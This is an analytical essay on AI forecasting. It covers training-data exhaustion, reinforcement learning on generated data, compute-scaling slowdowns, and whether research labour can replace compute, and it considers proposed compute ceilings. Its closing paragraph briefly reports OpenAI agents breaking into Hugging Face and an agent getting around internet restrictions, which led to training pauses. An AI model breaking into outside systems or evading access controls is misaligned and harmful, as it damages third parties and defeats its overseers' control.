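*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. The 2024 revision predicted that models would train on roughly all public human-written text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Between the two versions, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as curated text, and that models can usefully read the same text several times.

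Developers don't appear to have reached the limit yet. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for the web. Leading American laboratories, however, no longer publish such figures. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade, and sooner for mixture-of-experts models, which train on more text for a given amount of compute.

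Before they ran out of text to train on, developers found another source of data, which Benjamin Todd describes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A developer asks a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, which provide more data. Reinforcement learning of this kind used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, and Todd says it now uses the majority.

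The results surprised even people who expected them to be good. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had solved almost all of the problems, even in the hardest tier.

Replacing human text with generated data eases a shortage of data but takes more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that using a model's own step-by-step answers to train a model ten times larger would roughly double the compute needed. The increase can be much larger. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network.

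Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that it improves models surprisingly little for the compute it uses, and that most of the gain comes from letting them think for longer. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Todd replies that some of the skill carries over to other subjects. OpenAI's first reasoning model, for example, got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI apparently hadn't trained it for that. Models can also grade answers in subjects with no exact test, because judging an answer, such as a business plan, is easier than writing one.

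The 2022 date for running out of high-quality text was too early, and better use of the same text postponed the limit. Developers then bypassed it for tasks with checkable answers. For long-term work such as running a company, they may still need human data that hardly exists. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast assumed that developers would keep training ever larger models on ever more human text. In the terms used earlier, human text was a current-method requirement, so running out of it could only have set a date for the end of that method.

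### By about 2030, or much later

Todd thinks AI will probably either reach artificial general intelligence by about 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. 80,000 Hours defines artificial general intelligence as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd argues that the inputs to AI research can't keep growing at the recent rate for much longer.

AI chip output has grown faster than the rest of the chip industry by taking over production lines that used to make phone processors. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd says ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more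 efficient each year, compute would grow about 1.6x a year, compared with 3x to 5x recently.

Electricity and people are limited too. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can multiply its researchers by ten every four years for long. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and researchers slows sharply, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years.

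These limits would make AI less likely to arrive in any given year after 2030, for the reasons given in the last section, but they don't imply that it would arrive much later. A tenfold increase in compute takes 2.1 years if compute grows 3x a year, and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5x. So if AI needs ten times the compute of 2030, it could still arrive by 2036 at the slower rate. Todd allows for this, giving 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that each number could easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

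*Slowdown After 2028* gives a much later date from similar assumptions. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, falling from 5x a year to about 1.6x. Repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Both calculations are correct. The earlier date is based on the time needed for another tenfold increase, and the later one on the time needed to repeat all the scaling since ChatGPT, so they differ mainly because of different assumptions about how far AI still has to go.

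Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown even if the factories could be built. A laboratory can rent a small cluster almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a large data centre takes one to three years. At a scale of around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If past trends simply continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits delay this to about 2035.

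The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2x a year when Epoch AI made that forecast, and its latest estimate is 3x. xAI also built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. But most of the forecast delay comes at larger scales, so one fast year is weak evidence against the forecast.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown sooner because developers are using up gains they can make only once. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* from February 2026, he said reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and tenfold again after that. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If Todd is right that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, developers have already used the first tenfold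 increase. Ord also warned that scores might keep rising because developers were spending more on each answer, so a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the slowdown.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that effective compute grows even if AI's share of the economy stays constant. Better methods multiply it by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, so it increases tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate while developers' compute grew much more slowly than before.

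### Task length when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite, that better methods come from experiments and experiments take compute. Their model predicts METR's time horizon and has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute for training, A is the efficiency of methods, and E is the compute for experiments. λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation holds once growth is steady.

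From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that when training and experiments keep constant shares of compute, the model fits these trends only if the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's growth rate would then halve the horizon's.

They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose developers trained several sizes with the same methods. Within each family, a tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by about 2.8x. OpenAI's horizon grew almost tenfold for each tenfold increase in its compute. In their model, the difference comes from better methods that the extra compute helped researchers find.

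Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The test also gave weak evidence that extra compute helps less at larger scales. If so, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

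The main weakness of this argument is that many things grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, including the number of researchers, so the parallel trends in compute and the horizon don't prove that compute caused the horizon to grow. The horizon has also doubled about every four months since 2024, instead of every seven, with no matching acceleration in compute. Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, which suggests that a new method can raise the horizon faster than the model predicts. Ord could answer that the speedup came from moving compute into reinforcement learning, which developers can do only once.

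If the faster trend continues from METR's estimate of 16 hours in May 2026, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by about the middle of 2027, too early for a slowdown starting in 2028 to delay that milestone. At an 80% success rate, 80,000 Hours puts the current horizon at about three hours, and at the same pace AI would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028, just as the slowdown would begin. The delay therefore matters most for milestones well beyond that, such as AI that can manage a research programme for years.

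The model also lets us check the reply to Ord. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, if compute for experiments grew only 1.4x a year, methods would improve at about the same rate, and effective compute would take 3.5 years to increase tenfold instead of 1.6.

### Whether research needs ever more compute

A slowdown in compute would delay AI much less if researchers could make the same discoveries with the chips they have. The supply of compute would also keep growing for years after chip sales levelled off, because old chips keep working. When sales are growing 2.5x a year, a year of sales at today's rate equals about 90% of all the chips in use. If sales stayed at that rate, the total would nearly double in the first year and exceed five times today's amount after five years, minus any chips that wore out.

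Developers can also run an existing model for longer on a single problem. OpenAI says its models wrote more than 100 billion tokens in reaching their claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Todd estimates that someone willing to pay 100,000 times more per answer could get abilities about two years early. Running a model for longer helps most with a milestone that AI needs to reach only once, and much less with one that requires AI to do ordinary jobs at a price employers will pay.

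The most important reply is that AI could do the research itself. Todd thinks this could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. He cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees say AI's boost to their coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But he also cautions that if coding is half of an engineer's work, making it ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, faster coding will help them just as little.

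Economists express the disagreement as a question about whether labour can replace compute in research. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that it can't, so the model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. Their appendix adds labour, using an estimate that it contributes about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, as long as the number of staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. The same formula gives a very different result if AI systems count as staff, because ten times as much labour with the same compute would multiply research input by 10^0.67, or 4.7.

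In that formula, labour can replace compute without limit, but the evidence on whether this is possible is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted data from four AI laboratories in two ways. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes when research compute was measured in the ordinary way. But they looked like complements once the analysis allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, which would mean that extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

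The history of the transformer gives some support to both results. Google researchers trained the larger of the original models in three and a half days on eight chips, so the invention needed very little compute. But the experiments with LSTMs showed that most of the transformer's advantage over older networks appears only at large scale, so a laboratory limited to small experiments could have underestimated it.

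In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concludes that there is a good chance compute won't prevent a period of rapid acceleration. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. I find that plausible for a limited burst of progress. The case for a long one is weaker, because methods would have to keep improving quickly after researchers had tried the ideas that take little compute to test.

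### Limits set by choice

Governments could also limit supply deliberately. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed an international ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the amount used to train Grok 4.

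A ceiling on compute prevents a milestone only while the milestone needs more compute than the ceiling allows, and new methods reduce the compute needed. If methods became 2.7x more efficient every year, a training run at the ceiling would match Grok 4 in a little over six years. It would probably take longer, since some improvements help only large models and a ceiling would restrict the experiments that find new improvements. But nobody knows how little compute AI could need to do nearly all human intellectual work, so nobody can choose a ceiling that is certain to prevent it.

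For this reason the institute's draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or efficient. The ceiling stops the growth of S, the supply, while the research ban is meant to stop the growth of K, the knowledge that lowers the requirement. The ban would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers and share it in a short document.

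In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused all other training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. By mid-November Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses don't seem to have held up new models for long.
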